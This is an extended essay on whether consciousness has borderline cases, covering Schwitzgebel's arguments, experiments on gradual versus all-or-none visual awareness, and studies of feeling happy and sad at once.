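Schwitzgebel argues that the boundary between having no experience and having some is blurred, so that for some creatures, or at some moments in a person's life, there is no fact about whether experience is present. This is a stronger claim than that people often can't tell whether a creature has experiences. A review of Michael Tye's *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the difference with earthworms, which move about with apparent purpose but have rudimentary nervous systems. Perhaps nobody could ever settle whether earthworms are conscious, but there might still be a fact about it.

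He reaches this conclusion by elimination. Either nothing is conscious, or everything is, or a sharp line divides the conscious from the rest, or there are borderline cases. He finds the two extreme views hard to believe, and adds that they don't avoid the choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. Someone who thinks every electron is conscious still has to say which collections of electrons are conscious as a whole. Someone who thinks "consciousness" names nothing real still needs a term for the difference between a person feeling pain and a person in dreamless sleep, and the same choice arises for that term.

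His case against a sharp line starts from scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information is conscious if it is sufficiently available across the brain. Other theories require flexible learning, memory that lasts long enough, or the ability to represent one's own mental states. All these conditions come in degrees, and none of the theories gives a reason to think that experience begins at one exact point on the scale.

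Lee illustrates a problem with denying that there can be borderline cases of experience by imagining an operation that removes a patient's brain one atom at a time. The patient is conscious at the beginning and not at the end. If borderline cases are impossible, removing one particular atom must end the patient's experience.

A defender of the sharp line could reply that gradual causes often have sudden effects. Water cools steadily and then freezes, and a wooden beam bends a little more with each added kilogram and then snaps. Schwitzgebel argues that freezing and snapping take time, so anyone who looks closely enough will find intermediate stages. He adds that such changes are easy to notice because many properties change together. Ice, for example, can hold up a coin, and a broken beam drops its load.

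If experience always began suddenly, there should be matching sudden changes whenever it begins, and Schwitzgebel doesn't find them. Waking up is fairly sudden, but people already have experiences when they dream. The start of rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the phase with the longest and most story-like dreams, doesn't mark the beginning either, because people often report dreams from other phases. Under general anaesthesia, some people are apparently conscious at times, and different brain networks can change at different moments. A fetus develops with no visible instant at which everything changes, and even birth takes a while. Capacities across the animal kingdom form something close to a continuum. Schwitzgebel allows that sudden transitions may be typical, but a single gradual one would be enough for a borderline case.

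The defender could instead suppose that experience switches on while almost nothing else changes. Schwitzgebel thinks this makes experience nearly irrelevant, because it could appear or vanish without any comparable difference to memory, attention or action. Researchers who rely on these as evidence would miss the change.

Schwitzgebel calls a more modest version of the sharp line the Luminous Penny View. On this view, a creature might have only the smallest possible amount of experience, like a person who owns a single penny, and still differ sharply from a creature with none. This is the "bent" picture with a definite zero, proposed as a theory about nature. Because the first step is so small, we should not expect it to have large effects.

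Schwitzgebel objects that no animal seems to have only a minimal amount of experience. A lizard has complex vision, so if it sees consciously at all, it presumably experiences more than one grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, whose senses are also more than minimal. A creature with so little experience would have to be something like a thermostat, which registers only whether a room is too cold. The inference from rich senses to rich experience is less secure than the other steps in the argument, because much of what human senses register never reaches experience, including most of what keeps a person upright while walking. An animal could perhaps have rich senses and very little experience, but anyone who defends this view would have to explain why the amount should be so small.

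Schwitzgebel acknowledges that his argument depends on accepting that experience arises from ordinary biological or functional processes. He notes that someone certain that borderline cases are impossible could instead reject theories on which it does. Porter argues against computation in this way.

Even if Schwitzgebel is right, it isn't obvious that fading colours are borderline cases of experience. Tye once suggested that a tone dying away into silence might be one. He later changed his mind because the listener is conscious of hearing throughout and simply hears silence at the end. Likewise, someone watching the sky at dusk ends up seeing grey, so the loss of blue is a change in what the experience is like. There may be no exact moment when the last trace of blue disappears, but the person is definitely having an experience throughout, and only its character is borderline, as with turquoise.

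### Imagining the in-between

The main objection to borderline consciousness is that nobody can conceive of it. A person can imagine that it is like something to be a certain snail, or that it is like nothing. If they try to imagine something in between, they either picture a blank or give the snail dim sensations, which are already experiences. The same thing happens with waking up. People can remember feeling confused and not knowing where they were, but that confusion was already an experience.

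Schwitzgebel grants that this is highly intuitive but replies that the request can't be met. Meeting it would require saying what a borderline state is definitely like, and a state that was definitely like anything wouldn't be borderline. He compares this to looking for borderline baldness with a filter that lets only clearly bald people through. The search would fail whether or not borderline cases existed.

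Schwitzgebel also compares borderline consciousness to imaginary numbers. Nobody can hold 3*i* pebbles, where *i* is the square root of minus one, but such numbers involve no contradiction, and physicists use them. The comparison is a little generous to his view, because mathematicians can state exact rules for imaginary numbers and, as he admits, nobody yet has a theory for identifying which states are borderline conscious. If researchers knew, for example, that a workspace of one size was definitely conscious and a somewhat smaller one definitely wasn't, they could study the sizes in between, and the idea of borderline consciousness would become familiar.

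Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon both build arguments on the difficulty of conceiving borderline cases of consciousness. As Schwitzgebel reports it, Antony's argument is that someone who understands a vague concept can imagine its borderline cases. Someone who understands "bald", for example, can imagine a whole row of men with less and less hair, including the borderline cases. A similar row for "conscious state" would, he says, need something that changes gradually. It can't be qualia or a point of view, because anything that has them at all is already conscious. It can't be brain structure either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness is neutral about whether consciousness is physical, so understanding the concept doesn't enable anyone to sort a row of brains. Antony concludes that the concept has no borderline cases.

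In *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), Simon reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He starts from the principle that any borderline case has a description that could show a competent speaker why it is borderline. For a borderline bald man, a description of his hair would do. Simon then appeals to zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no experience. If zombies are conceivable, a speaker can hear a complete physical description of a creature and coherently suppose that it has no experience, so no physical description could show that the creature is a borderline case. Descriptions of falling asleep, or of a sound growing fainter, also fail, because each is consistent with the experience having stopped at an exact moment.

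Schwitzgebel replies to both that people may have only a partial grasp of consciousness. In 1500, people used the concepts of gold and life successfully while misunderstanding their boundaries. They might well have thought that there were borderline cases between lead and gold but none between living and nonliving things, which is closer to the reverse of the truth. Antony himself suggests that the concept of consciousness could change as the concept of life did, and Simon considers the possibility that people will adopt new concepts for describing borderline cases.

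With these concessions, the two arguments may well show that the present concept of consciousness provides no way to recognise a borderline case, but a fact about the concept doesn't establish that experience itself has sharp boundaries in nature. Any argument from sharp boundaries to a conclusion about computers needs that stronger claim.

A harder objection for Schwitzgebel is that a bald man with a few hairs is closer to the borderline than a bald man with none, but it isn't clear that one definite experience is ever closer to being no experience than another. Schwitzgebel offers two replies without committing to either. The first is that consciousness could have borderline cases but no degrees, as vehicles seem to. Cars, bicycles and buses all seem equally to be vehicles, yet a motor home with its wheels off, or a piece of cardboard that someone is using as a sled, is a borderline vehicle.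 The second is that experiences that are less vivid, or less available to the rest of the mind, might be closer to the borderline, in which case consciousness would have both borderline cases and degrees.

David Papineau finds a different kind of indeterminacy. He imagines a language with a word for whale oil, whose speakers begin to use a petroleum product that looks and works the same. Nothing in their earlier use of the word settles whether it covers the new product. Papineau thinks that "conscious" could similarly pick out either a property of nerve cells or a role that other materials could play, with no fact about which. This indeterminacy is between kinds of property, so it doesn't require consciousness to come in degrees. Carruthers similarly holds that nothing in the concept settles how to extend it to animals, although the animals he has in mind resemble humans to varying degrees.

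Others think experience comes in degrees and begins gradually. Lopez describes a transition from completely unconscious to completely conscious states with at least one state in between. McGinn, in *Degrees of Consciousness*, recognises degrees and rejects a sharp division between the conscious and the unconscious mind, though he uses "conscious" broadly enough to cover knowing someone's name. Schwitzgebel lists McGinn's earlier work as rejecting borderline cases.

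Schwitzgebel suggests that panpsychists and supporters of integrated information theory could hold that consciousness comes in degrees but begins sharply. Panpsychists think that consciousness exists even in the simplest things, and integrated information theory ties it to how far a system works as a unified whole. Both groups can accept extremely simple conscious systems, so they can say where the luminous penny goes.

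The table shows the four combinations. Its last column lists philosophers who could accept each combination because their arguments address only one of the two questions or leave one open.

| Combination | Everyday comparison | Who defends it | Who could accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No degrees, no borderline cases** | Being exactly four | Bayne, Hohwy and Owen; Carruthers, for the mental states of adult humans | Antony; Simon |
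| **Degrees, no borderline cases** | Having money | Panpsychists and integrated information theorists, on Schwitzgebel's account of who is best placed to do so | Antony; Simon; Lee |
| **No degrees, borderline cases** | Having a brain | Carruthers, for animals and infants; Papineau, if unsettled reference counts as a borderline case | Schwitzgebel |
| **Degrees and borderline cases** | Being bald | Lopez; McGinn, in a broad sense of "conscious" | Schwitzgebel; Lee |

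## Do faint sights switch on or fade in?

Psychologists have looked for the beginning of experience on a much shorter timescale than waking up or going under anaesthetic. They show people a word, shape or colour so briefly, or with so much interference, that people see it only some of the time, and then ask how clearly they saw it. If sights switch on, most answers should be "clearly" or "not at all", whereas if they fade in, many should fall in between.

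### The attentional blink

The attentional blink, which Maier and Abdel Rahman used with Greek speakers, mostly affects the second of two targets when it comes soon after the first. *Attention Increases the Temporal Precision of Conscious Perception* puts the affected period at roughly 100 to 600 milliseconds after a target the observer has identified. But people usually detect a second target that immediately follows the first.

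Sergent and Dehaene (2004), in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, asked how visible the second target is during the blink. Participants watched a stream of four-letter strings, most of them meaningless consonants. The first target was XOOX or OXXO, and on two-thirds of the trials participants had to report its two middle letters. The second target was a number word. Participants rated its visibility by moving a cursor along a 21-position scale labeled only at its ends.

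The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale. During the attentional blink, participants either identified the word as well as they did at other times or did not detect it at all, so the experience seems to switch on rather than fade in.

A scale labelled only at its ends might push people towards extreme ratings, so Sergent and Dehaene tried the same scale on a different task. A number word or a blank appeared for one of six durations, from 14 to 86 milliseconds, followed by a mask, a pattern that interferes with seeing whatever came just before it. The ratings for each duration formed a single hump, which moved steadily up the scale as the duration increased. People can evidently use the middle of the scale, so the scale alone doesn't explain the two groups of ratings in the blink task.

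Visibility ratings under masking don't always form a single hump, however. *The graded and dichotomous nature of visual awareness* (Windey, Vermeiren and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments by Del Cul and colleagues in which people judged whether a masked digit was larger or smaller than five. Visibility rose most steeply as the delay before the mask increased from 33 to 66 milliseconds, and the ratings again clustered at the ends of the 21-point scale.

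### How graded parts make a switch

Sergent and Dehaene's result fits global workspace theory. In the version Dehaene and his colleagues developed, the broadcast that makes a perception conscious begins with "ignition". A stimulus that is strong enough and gets enough attention activates the front of the brain and the parietal region, which then reinforce activity in the visual areas further back. The whole network then keeps itself active. In a computer model of the blink, the first target occupies the workspace and keeps the second from igniting it.

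Neurons fire at rates that vary smoothly, so it may seem strange that they should behave like a switch. A single equation shows how this can happen:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(wx + I)

Here x is the activity of a group of cells, with zero set at a middling level, and dx/dt is how fast that activity changes. The term −x pulls activity back toward zero. I is the input from outside, and w is how strongly the group excites itself. The function tanh is a smooth curve that stays between −1 and 1, because cells can't fire without limit.

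The activity settles where the two terms balance, so that x = tanh(wx + I). The table gives the settled level as the input slowly rises, for one group with weak self-excitation and one with strong self-excitation. The second group starts with low activity.

| Input I | Activity when w = 0.5 | Activity when w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.93 |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | −0.87 |
| 0.52 | 0.70 | −0.77 |
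| 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

With w = 0.5, activity changes smoothly with the input. With w = 2, activity barely changes until the input reaches about 0.533, then jumps. Past that point, each rise in activity feeds back and causes a further rise faster than the activity can decay. This equation can produce such jumps only when w is greater than 1.

The second group turns off again only when the input falls to about −0.533. Between the two tipping points, the group has two stable levels, and its history determines which one it is in. A short burst of strong input can therefore leave it on after the input returns to zero, just as ignition is supposed to outlast a flash on a screen. Windey and colleagues describe recordings from inside the human brain that are consistent with this. When people consciously perceived a masked word, distant regions showed sustained, coordinated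 activity more than 300 milliseconds after the word appeared. Random fluctuations near a tipping point would also explain why a person sees a stimulus on one trial and misses an identical one on the next.

Everything in the equation varies continuously. During the leap, x passes through every value between low and high, but it can't stay at any of them. So a system of gradually changing quantities can have sharply different states, which matters for the argument that no computation could produce an all-or-nothing experience. Activity in the "on" state also varies, from 0.96 at zero input to 0.99 at an input of 0.6, so a sight could switch on and still be stronger or weaker.

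All-or-none parts can also produce a graded whole. If a thousand such groups each had a slightly different tipping point, their total activity would rise almost smoothly with the input, even though each group jumped. Windey and colleagues give the example of a compact disc, which stores music as all-or-none digits but can play a sound that grows steadily louder. So we can't tell whether the whole brain switches just from knowing whether its parts are graded, and the equation can't show which kind of network produces sight.

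### Four steps from nothing to clear

Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006), in *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, challenged Sergent and Dehaene's conclusion with a different instrument, the Perceptual Awareness Scale. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard had devised it with the help of participants. As Overgaard and Sandberg (2021), in *The Perceptual Awareness Scale*, recall, people in the original study looked at briefly presented shapes and invented their own categories for how clearly they saw them. They could have two categories or a hundred. Some began with six, found that they couldn't tell their own categories apart, and revised them. Everyone ended up with four:

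| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **No experience** | Not even a faint sensation that anything appeared |
| **Brief glimpse** | Something was there, but the viewer has no idea what |
| **Almost clear experience** | A somewhat blurry sight, with some idea of what it was |
| **Clear experience** | The viewer saw the whole thing without difficulty |

In the 2006 experiment, people saw simple textures for varying lengths of time, judged which of two orientations each texture had, and rated how clearly they had seen it on a four-step scale. They used all four steps, and their accuracy differed at each one. Overgaard and his colleagues concluded that conscious perception has several levels.

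This conclusion is less secure than it looks, because intermediate accuracy can come from averaging over two sharply different kinds of trial. Suppose that people either saw a texture perfectly or missed it completely, but used the scale carelessly and rated some trials of both kinds as a "brief glimpse". If half of those trials were perfect and half were guesses between two orientations, accuracy for "brief glimpse" would be 75 per cent, midway between 50 per cent for pure guessing and 100 per cent for perfect sight.

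Averages can also make all-or-none reports look graded when researchers plot clarity against time, as Windey and colleagues point out. Suppose people only ever choose the lowest rating, 1, or the highest, 4. If they choose 4 on 20 per cent of trials at 20 milliseconds, 50 per cent at 40 and 80 per cent at 60, the average rating rises from 1.6 to 2.5 to 3.4, even though nobody gave an intermediate rating.

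The curves from the two camps may not differ much. In the 2006 experiment, each extra 10 milliseconds made one of the top two ratings four times more likely. If this refers to the odds, as it probably does, the share of such ratings would rise from 10 to 90 per cent in about 32 milliseconds. Del Cul and colleagues found a steep rise over a similar span, from 33 to 66 milliseconds, and took it as a sign of a switch.

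The scale affects the answers. In Ramsøy and Overgaard's original study, people who could choose only "seen" or "unseen" often answered correctly about things they had called unseen, which looked like strong evidence of unconscious perception. With four steps, people who chose "no experience" did no better than chance. Overgaard and Sandberg explain that beginners tend to call a sight unconscious if they can't tell what it was, even when they felt that something was there. They recommend at least 40 practice trials, in which the experimenter interrupts to ask why the person chose a rating.

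A rating scale with more steps is not always better. When only two of 21 positions are labelled, people have to decide for themselves what the other 19 mean, and someone holding down a key to move a cursor may run to the end. Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, report that such a scale drew extra ratings towards its ends, though not enough to turn a distribution with one peak into one with two. A scale with four labelled steps may have the opposite effect, because people who see all four on every trial may feel they ought to use them.

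Sergent and Dehaene's finding that the attentional blink produces two groups of ratings has also not replicated reliably. Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn (2010) followed it up in *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink*, and *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* (2021) reports that they found intermediate ratings for both words and single characters.

### The colour of a word and its meaning

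Windey and Cleeremans noticed that the two camps had generally used different stimuli. Studies with shapes, colours and textures tended to find gradual change, while studies with digits and words tended to find sudden change. They proposed that both camps are right, because simple features such as colour appear gradually and meanings appear all at once.

Their example is the word "BOW" in red letters. Whether a person sees 5, 50 or 95 per cent of its pixels, they experience the same red. They may recognise one letter from a few pixels and several from more, but they see the word only when enough of all three letters is visible. The red can come into view gradually, but there is no halfway stage between seeing some letters and seeing a word.

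To test the proposal, Windey and his colleagues changed the task but kept the display the same. A coloured digit appeared for between 10 and 80 milliseconds, with a mask before and after it. In one half of the experiment, people judged whether the digit was red or blue, and in the other, whether it was larger or smaller than five. Each time, they also rated its visibility on the four-step scale. Accuracy and visibility both rose more steeply with display time when people judged the number than when they judged the colour, although the averages over all durations were about the same for both tasks.

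This does not prove that the experience of a number switches on, by the researchers' own reasoning about averages. Their count of individual ratings shows that people used the middle steps on about a third of trials in both tasks. If the experience switched on, people should have rarely or never used those steps in the number task.

They then tried to remove gradual change from the display. Fourteen people saw coloured words for exactly 50 milliseconds and judged either the colour (red or blue) or the meaning (animal or object). They also rated on a three-step scale how far they had identified the stimulus "in its entirety". Participants again used every step in both tasks, but in the meaning task their accuracy was at chance for the lowest rating and about 90 per cent for both the middle and the highest. There seemed to be only two underlying states, seen and unseen, which people spread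 over three ratings.

For meaning, this is fairly good evidence of a jump, at least in what people could use to answer. The evidence that colour fades in is much weaker. Accuracy in the colour task rose slightly from one rating to the next, but neither step was statistically significant, and even the difference between the lowest and highest ratings narrowly missed significance. The wording of the scale may partly explain this. Someone who saw a flash of red without reading the word could truthfully say they hadn't identified the whole stimulus and still get the colour right every time. A later experiment, which Windey and Cleeremans mention, did find more middle ratings in a simple task than in a more complex one.

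Their argument that colour is graded also has a problem. They point out that yellow passes into orange with no sharp boundary, while one letter does not pass into another. This is true of how hues resemble each other, but it doesn't follow that the experience of any one hue arrives gradually. Their red "BOW" suggests otherwise. If 5 per cent of the pixels already give an experience of the same red, the red is fully there from the start, and only the area it covers increases. Someone who thinks that blue is either present or absent could accept everything in that example.

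Sid Kouider and colleagues developed this idea in 2010 into the partial awareness hypothesis. It says that people become aware of each level of a stimulus, such as a line, a letter or a word, in an all-or-none way, and that they can be aware of one level but not another. Someone who reports a "brief glimpse" of a word might have fully experienced two of its letters. Windey and colleagues object that a patch of colour has no such levels, yet people still give it intermediate ratings. The objection holds only if those ratings reflect people's experience of the colour itself and not, for example, how much of the patch they saw.

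An experiment by Kim and Chong (2021), which Overgaard and Sandberg discuss, suggests how even a simple pattern could have separate parts. Kim and Chong laid fine stripes over coarse ones. As they made the combination harder to see, reports of the fine stripes fell off faster than reports of the coarse ones. A blurry sight might therefore be a complete experience of the coarse information without the fine. Overgaard and Sandberg doubt this explanation, because the brain processes coarse information quickly, yet people take longer to respond when they rate a sight as unclear.

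Del Pin and colleagues (2020) showed people eight objects in a circle, then a line pointing to where one had been. People chose between two pictures or two words, one of which matched the missing object. If a vague sight were a collection of fragments, pictures should help more than words, since they offer more details to match. But people did equally well with both, which suggests that experience fades as a whole instead of losing one feature at a time. *Weak experiences sufficient for creating illusory figures that influence perception* (2017) argues for the same conclusion.

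Zivony, Shanny and Lamy (2018), in *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink*, found that the blink impaired people's reports of the second target's identity or category more than their reports of its colour. Outside the blink, people did about equally well on both kinds of report. People can evidently notice something's colour without grasping its meaning, but this doesn't show whether they come to see the colour gradually.

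### Blurred colours and blind guesses

Researchers can avoid visibility ratings by asking people to reproduce what they saw. A participant might choose the target's colour from a wheel, and the error is then the angle between the chosen colour and the correct one. To interpret the errors, researchers often use a mixture model, which assumes that people have some information about the target on some trials and guess at random on the rest:

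P(error) = (1 − g) × B(error; σ) + g × U(error)

B is a bell-shaped curve around the correct colour, and σ is its width. U is an even spread of errors around the whole wheel, and g is the share of guesses. If the blink makes colours vague, σ should increase. If it removes some colours completely and leaves the rest untouched, g should increase and σ should stay the same.

Asplund and colleagues tried this by asking people to report the colours of two squares in a stream of coloured circles. When the second square came soon after the first, g increased but σ did not, and the researchers concluded that awareness of the second square was all-or-none. *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli* (2016) applied the method to a single faint striped patch. Drawing attention to the patch's location 100 or even 400 milliseconds after it appeared made people better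 at reproducing its orientation. The paper interpreted this as a discrete change, in which late attention brings into consciousness a sight that would otherwise have been lost.

*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory* (2020) disputes the reading of the colour results, arguing that the estimate of σ has a ceiling. As a signal gets weaker, the errors spread out until σ is close to the ceiling, and any further weakening looks like extra guessing. In the data from the coloured squares, σ was near the ceiling even at the longest gaps, where the blink should have almost no effect. It had little room to increase, so a colour that only became fainter during the blink could have produced the same result. The model's two numbers are therefore not a reliable way to tell switching from fading, especially for very weak sights.

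Whether faint sights switch on or fade in may depend partly on how people distribute their attention. Kumar and Srinivasan (2026), in *Gradedness of gist perception with scenes depends on concurrent task load*, cite an experiment with letters in which awareness was more graded when people attended to a wide area than to a narrow one. Their study varied how much attention people had left for a scene. Participants saw a ring of six letters over a grey photograph for a tenth of a second. They had to find an X or an N, then say whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and then rate its clarity on a four-point scale. The search was easy when the other letters were all O's and hard when they were varied.

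In the first experiment, which analysed data from 25 people, the contrast of the photographs ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Clarity ratings rose more gradually with contrast during the hard search than during the easy one. The curves that Kumar and Srinivasan fitted imply that going from a tenth to nine-tenths of the full rise in clarity took about 13 percentage points of extra contrast during the hard search and 8 during the easy one. A second experiment, with 37 people and varying visual noise, gave the same pattern.

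These curves again show average ratings, but the individual ratings show the same pattern. People chose "brief glimpse" more often during the hard search, so the gentler slope does not come only from averaging "not at all" with "absolutely clearly". Windey and Cleeremans would also expect people to grasp indoor and outdoor suddenly, because these are categories with a meaning. Kumar and Srinivasan's results suggest that the kind of content is not the only thing that matters, although people rated how clearly they saw the scene, which is not quite the same as whether they grasped what it was.

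Their explanation for the effect is less convincing. They propose that a hard search makes the brain suppress visual noise. To support this, they state in their abstract that accuracy with the noisiest scenes was higher during the hard search, but in their results it was lower, at about 57 per cent against 60.

### From the experience to the answer

All these studies measure what people do after they have seen something, and their responses may not vary in the same way as their experience. Pressing a key is all-or-none even if the evidence behind the decision built up gradually. *Modelling visibility judgments* reports that a model with only continuous quantities describes people's visibility ratings well. *Distinct neural bases of subcomponents of the attentional blink* (2025) likewise models the second target with two continuous quantities, the evidence that it appeared and the evidence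 for how it was tilted. Boundaries divide the possible combinations into three answers: tilted clockwise, tilted anticlockwise, or absent. Near a boundary, a tiny change in evidence can change the answer. If experience followed the evidence, it would change gradually even when people's reports changed abruptly.

A graded report could also hide a sharp difference. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* (2020) argues that current methods can't tell graded awareness apart from all-or-none awareness of something graded. Lopez acknowledged the same difficulty in her work on attention.

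Matthias Michel raised a version of this objection in 2019, arguing that the four-step scale measures the quality of what people perceive, not how conscious they are of it. For example, someone can be vividly aware of a distant figure whose face is only a blur. Overgaard and Sandberg reply that the example depends on a higher-order theory of consciousness, on which awareness of a perception is something additional to the perception. They would describe the same case as an experience with some clear parts, such as the figure's position and outline, and some unclear ones. They also warn that taking the objection seriously would mean discarding a great deal of other research, since supporters of most theories have relied on graded ratings of visibility. That would be a large loss, but it doesn't show that the ratings measure how conscious people are of what they perceive.

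Bayne, Hohwy and Owen suggested instead that people who choose the middle ratings are expressing uncertainty. Overgaard and Sandberg answered with an experiment in which researchers gave people false feedback. When the feedback was about their clarity ratings, both those ratings and their accuracy on the task fell, but accuracy did not fall when the feedback was about their confidence. Clarity and confidence therefore probably differ, although a clarity rating is still a judgement about an experience and could be wrong.

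Overgaard and Sandberg think we should believe people who describe their experiences as gradual unless someone shows otherwise, because nobody else has better access to those experiences. This is a reasonable starting point, but the row of painted patches showed that people can miss small differences between colours they are looking at directly. They might also miss a small jump between one faint sight and the next, or between a faint sight and none.

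Even perfectly accurate ratings would not show whether experience has a sharp beginning. The four-step scale makes people choose between "no experience" and "brief glimpse", with no option for a state in which neither answer is definitely right. Overgaard and Sandberg note that both sides usually accept some threshold between having no experience and having one. Their evidence for gradual perception is about how clear a sight can be above that threshold, so someone could accept all of it and still think the faintest glimpse of blue begins at an exact moment.

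## Do bittersweet feelings show that qualities can mix?

A student moving out of a college room at the end of the year may be happy about the summer and sad about leaving friends, and may insist that both feelings are there at once. This seems to be a problem for absolutists, who think that felt qualities are all-or-nothing. If happiness and sadness were separate, and each was either fully present or absent, one might expect the student to feel only one of them. Instead, the student seems to feel something partly happy and partly sad.

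Two feelings could both be fully present at once, just as two lamps can both be on in the same room without either being partly on. The objection's use of "partly" does not rule this out. Whether bittersweetness counts against the absolutist therefore depends on whether each feeling is partly present or both are fully present.

### Four ways to feel bittersweet

Bittersweetness might arise in any of four ways, which two piano notes can illustrate. A person might feel happiness and sadness at full strength, like two notes struck hard, each as loud as it would be alone. Both feelings might be present but each weakened by the other, like two notes played softly. Bittersweetness might instead be a single new quality, just as an untrained listener can hear two notes as one rich sound and be unable to pick out either. Or the student might be switching between happiness and sadness, as a pianist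 playing a trill switches between notes so fast that they seem to sound together.

| Account | What it predicts | Which sense of "absolute" it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Two full feelings** | At a single instant a person feels both, each as strongly as if it were alone | Mixture: each quality shuts the other out |
| **Two weaker feelings** | At a single instant a person feels both, and more of one goes with less of the other | Mixture, and also intensity: a quality has only one strength |
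| **One new blend** | The person is in a steady state with its own character, which "happy" and "sad" may describe badly | Mixture, but only if happiness and sadness survive inside the blend |
| **Fast alternation** | At a single instant a person feels only one, and reports of both run several instants together | None |

The blend is the hardest to classify. Bittersweetness might contain happiness in whatever way orange contains red, or it might be a distinct feeling that resembles happiness in one respect and sadness in another. If it is a distinct feeling, an absolutist could add it to the list of qualities without changing their view.

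### One scale or two?

Psychologists often ask people how they feel on a scale from 1, the most negative, to 9, the most positive. Vaccaro (2023), in *The neuroscience of ambivalent and ambiguous feelings*, points out that using this scale assumes that feeling more positive means feeling equally less negative, so nobody can report both. A student with mixed feelings at a farewell and a commuter who feels little at a bus stop might both answer 5. *How Are You Feeling?* (2015) makes the same point about the answer "So-so", which can mean indifference or a mix of good and bad feelings.

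James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett have defended the idea behind the single scale. In Russell's circumplex model, a person's basic feeling at any moment is one point on a circular map. The horizontal axis is valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and the vertical axis is activation, from sleepy to alert. "Happy" and "sad" lie almost exactly opposite each other, so in this model a person can't be at both points at once.

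This makes happiness and sadness opponents, much as Hering thought red and green were. If they cancelled out as red and green do in hue cancellation, a student with equal reasons to be happy and sad should feel neither. Bittersweetness would then be the emotional counterpart of reddish green, which is much stranger than orange.

Russell first expected happiness and sadness to have a correlation close to −1, so that people who were a little happier would be a little less sad all along the scale. In 1999 he and James Carroll changed the prediction. They now held that any happiness at all excludes sadness, and the reverse. A small example shows how different these predictions are. Suppose that five people rate their happiness and their sadness separately from 0 to 4, and that nobody feels both:

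| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Happiness** | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sadness** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The correlation is only about −0.56. If the pairs of ratings were instead 4 and 0, 3 and 1, 2 and 2, 1 and 3, and 0 and 4, the correlation would be exactly −1, even though three of the five people would feel both. The strength of a negative correlation therefore doesn't show whether happiness excludes sadness or mixes with it, so researchers have to count how many people feel both.

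Carroll and Russell showed that a rating scale can lead researchers to overcount people who feel happy and sad at once. They gave people a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to label the five points in between. Everybody put a negative word such as "sad" on the lowest of the five, and most people put "neutral" near the middle. Someone who picks a low number may therefore mean "I'm rather sad", which a researcher could easily misread as "I'm slightly happy". To avoid this, Carroll and Russell first asked people whether they felt happy, and asked how happy only if the answer was yes. With this method, just 11 per cent of their participants said that they were both happy and sad.

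The main rival to the circumplex is John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson's evaluative space model. It proposes two partly separate systems in the brain, one that responds to good things and one that responds to threats. Usually one rises as the other falls, which would explain why a single scale works so well on ordinary days. But both can be active together. Cacioppo and Berntson expected such states to be unpleasant, unstable and often brief, because an animal that wants to approach and flee at the same time can't easily do either.

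### Filmgoers, graduates and students moving out

Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001), in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, used Carroll and Russell's strict questions to survey people in situations more emotional than a typical day. They surveyed some filmgoers in Columbus, Ohio, before *Life Is Beautiful*, a comedy about a father and son in a concentration camp, and others after it. They also surveyed first-year students at Ohio State University returning their dormitory keys and University of Chicago students returning their caps and gowns after graduating, and compared them with other students surveyed on ordinary days. The filmgoers reported how they felt "right now, at this very moment", and the students answered similar surveys.

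| Emotional occasion | Number of people | Happy and sad at the ordinary time | Happy and sad on the occasion | Correlation on the occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After the film** | 177 | 10% | 44% | −0.43 |
| **Moving out** | 192 | 16% | 54% | −0.02 |
| **Graduation** | 115 | 20% | 50% | −0.16 |

The questionnaires included other pairs of opposites, such as calm and tense, or excited and depressed. People did not become reliably more likely to say yes to both halves of any of these pairs. That is good evidence that they weren't just agreeing with everything or ticking boxes at random, which would have made them more likely to say yes to both halves of every pair.

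Larsen and colleagues also considered whether the questions might create the feelings. A graduate who reads "Do you feel sad?" may think of departing friends and become sad, then read "Do you feel happy?" and think of the degree. They replied that nearly everyone has some reasons for happiness and some for sadness, so if the questions could create these feelings, they should produce mixed answers on ordinary days too. This is only partly convincing, because a graduate has unusually vivid reasons for both feelings, so the same question could have a much larger effect on graduation day. The order of the questions did change the answers, though not in a consistent direction. After the film, 54 per cent reported both feelings if "sad" came first and 35 per cent if "happy" did. Among the graduates, 36 per cent reported both if "sad" came first and 64 per cent if "happy" did.

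Sadness evidently didn't have to reduce happiness. On scales from 0 to 7, graduates averaged 5.08 for happiness and 2.07 for sadness, while students on an ordinary day averaged 4.27 and 0.83. Students moving out were much sadder than students on an ordinary day but about as happy. After the film, however, average happiness was lower than before it, and sadder filmgoers tended to be less happy.

It seems possible, then, to feel both emotions at full strength, but these averages include people who felt only one. The near-zero correlations can also mislead, because a graduate who cared deeply about college might feel both emotions more strongly than one who didn't, which would hide any tendency of each feeling to dampen the other. An older study by Ed Diener and Asghar Iran-Nejad, which followed people through emotional moments over six weeks, fits better with the idea that each feeling is weaker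 when the two occur together. Positive and negative emotions often occurred together at moderate levels, but strong emotion of one kind excluded the other. However, the study used the kind of scales that Carroll and Russell criticised.

Even on these emotional occasions, about half of the people didn't report both feelings. In a separate survey, Larsen and colleagues asked 203 students to describe a time when they had been happy and sad at once. Fifty-nine per cent did so. One woman who had lost a part in a play to her best friend was happy for her friend and sad to have lost. Thirty-six per cent left the space blank. A few described feelings that clearly weren't simultaneous, such as joy at hitting a home run and misery during a summer with a leg broken on the same run.

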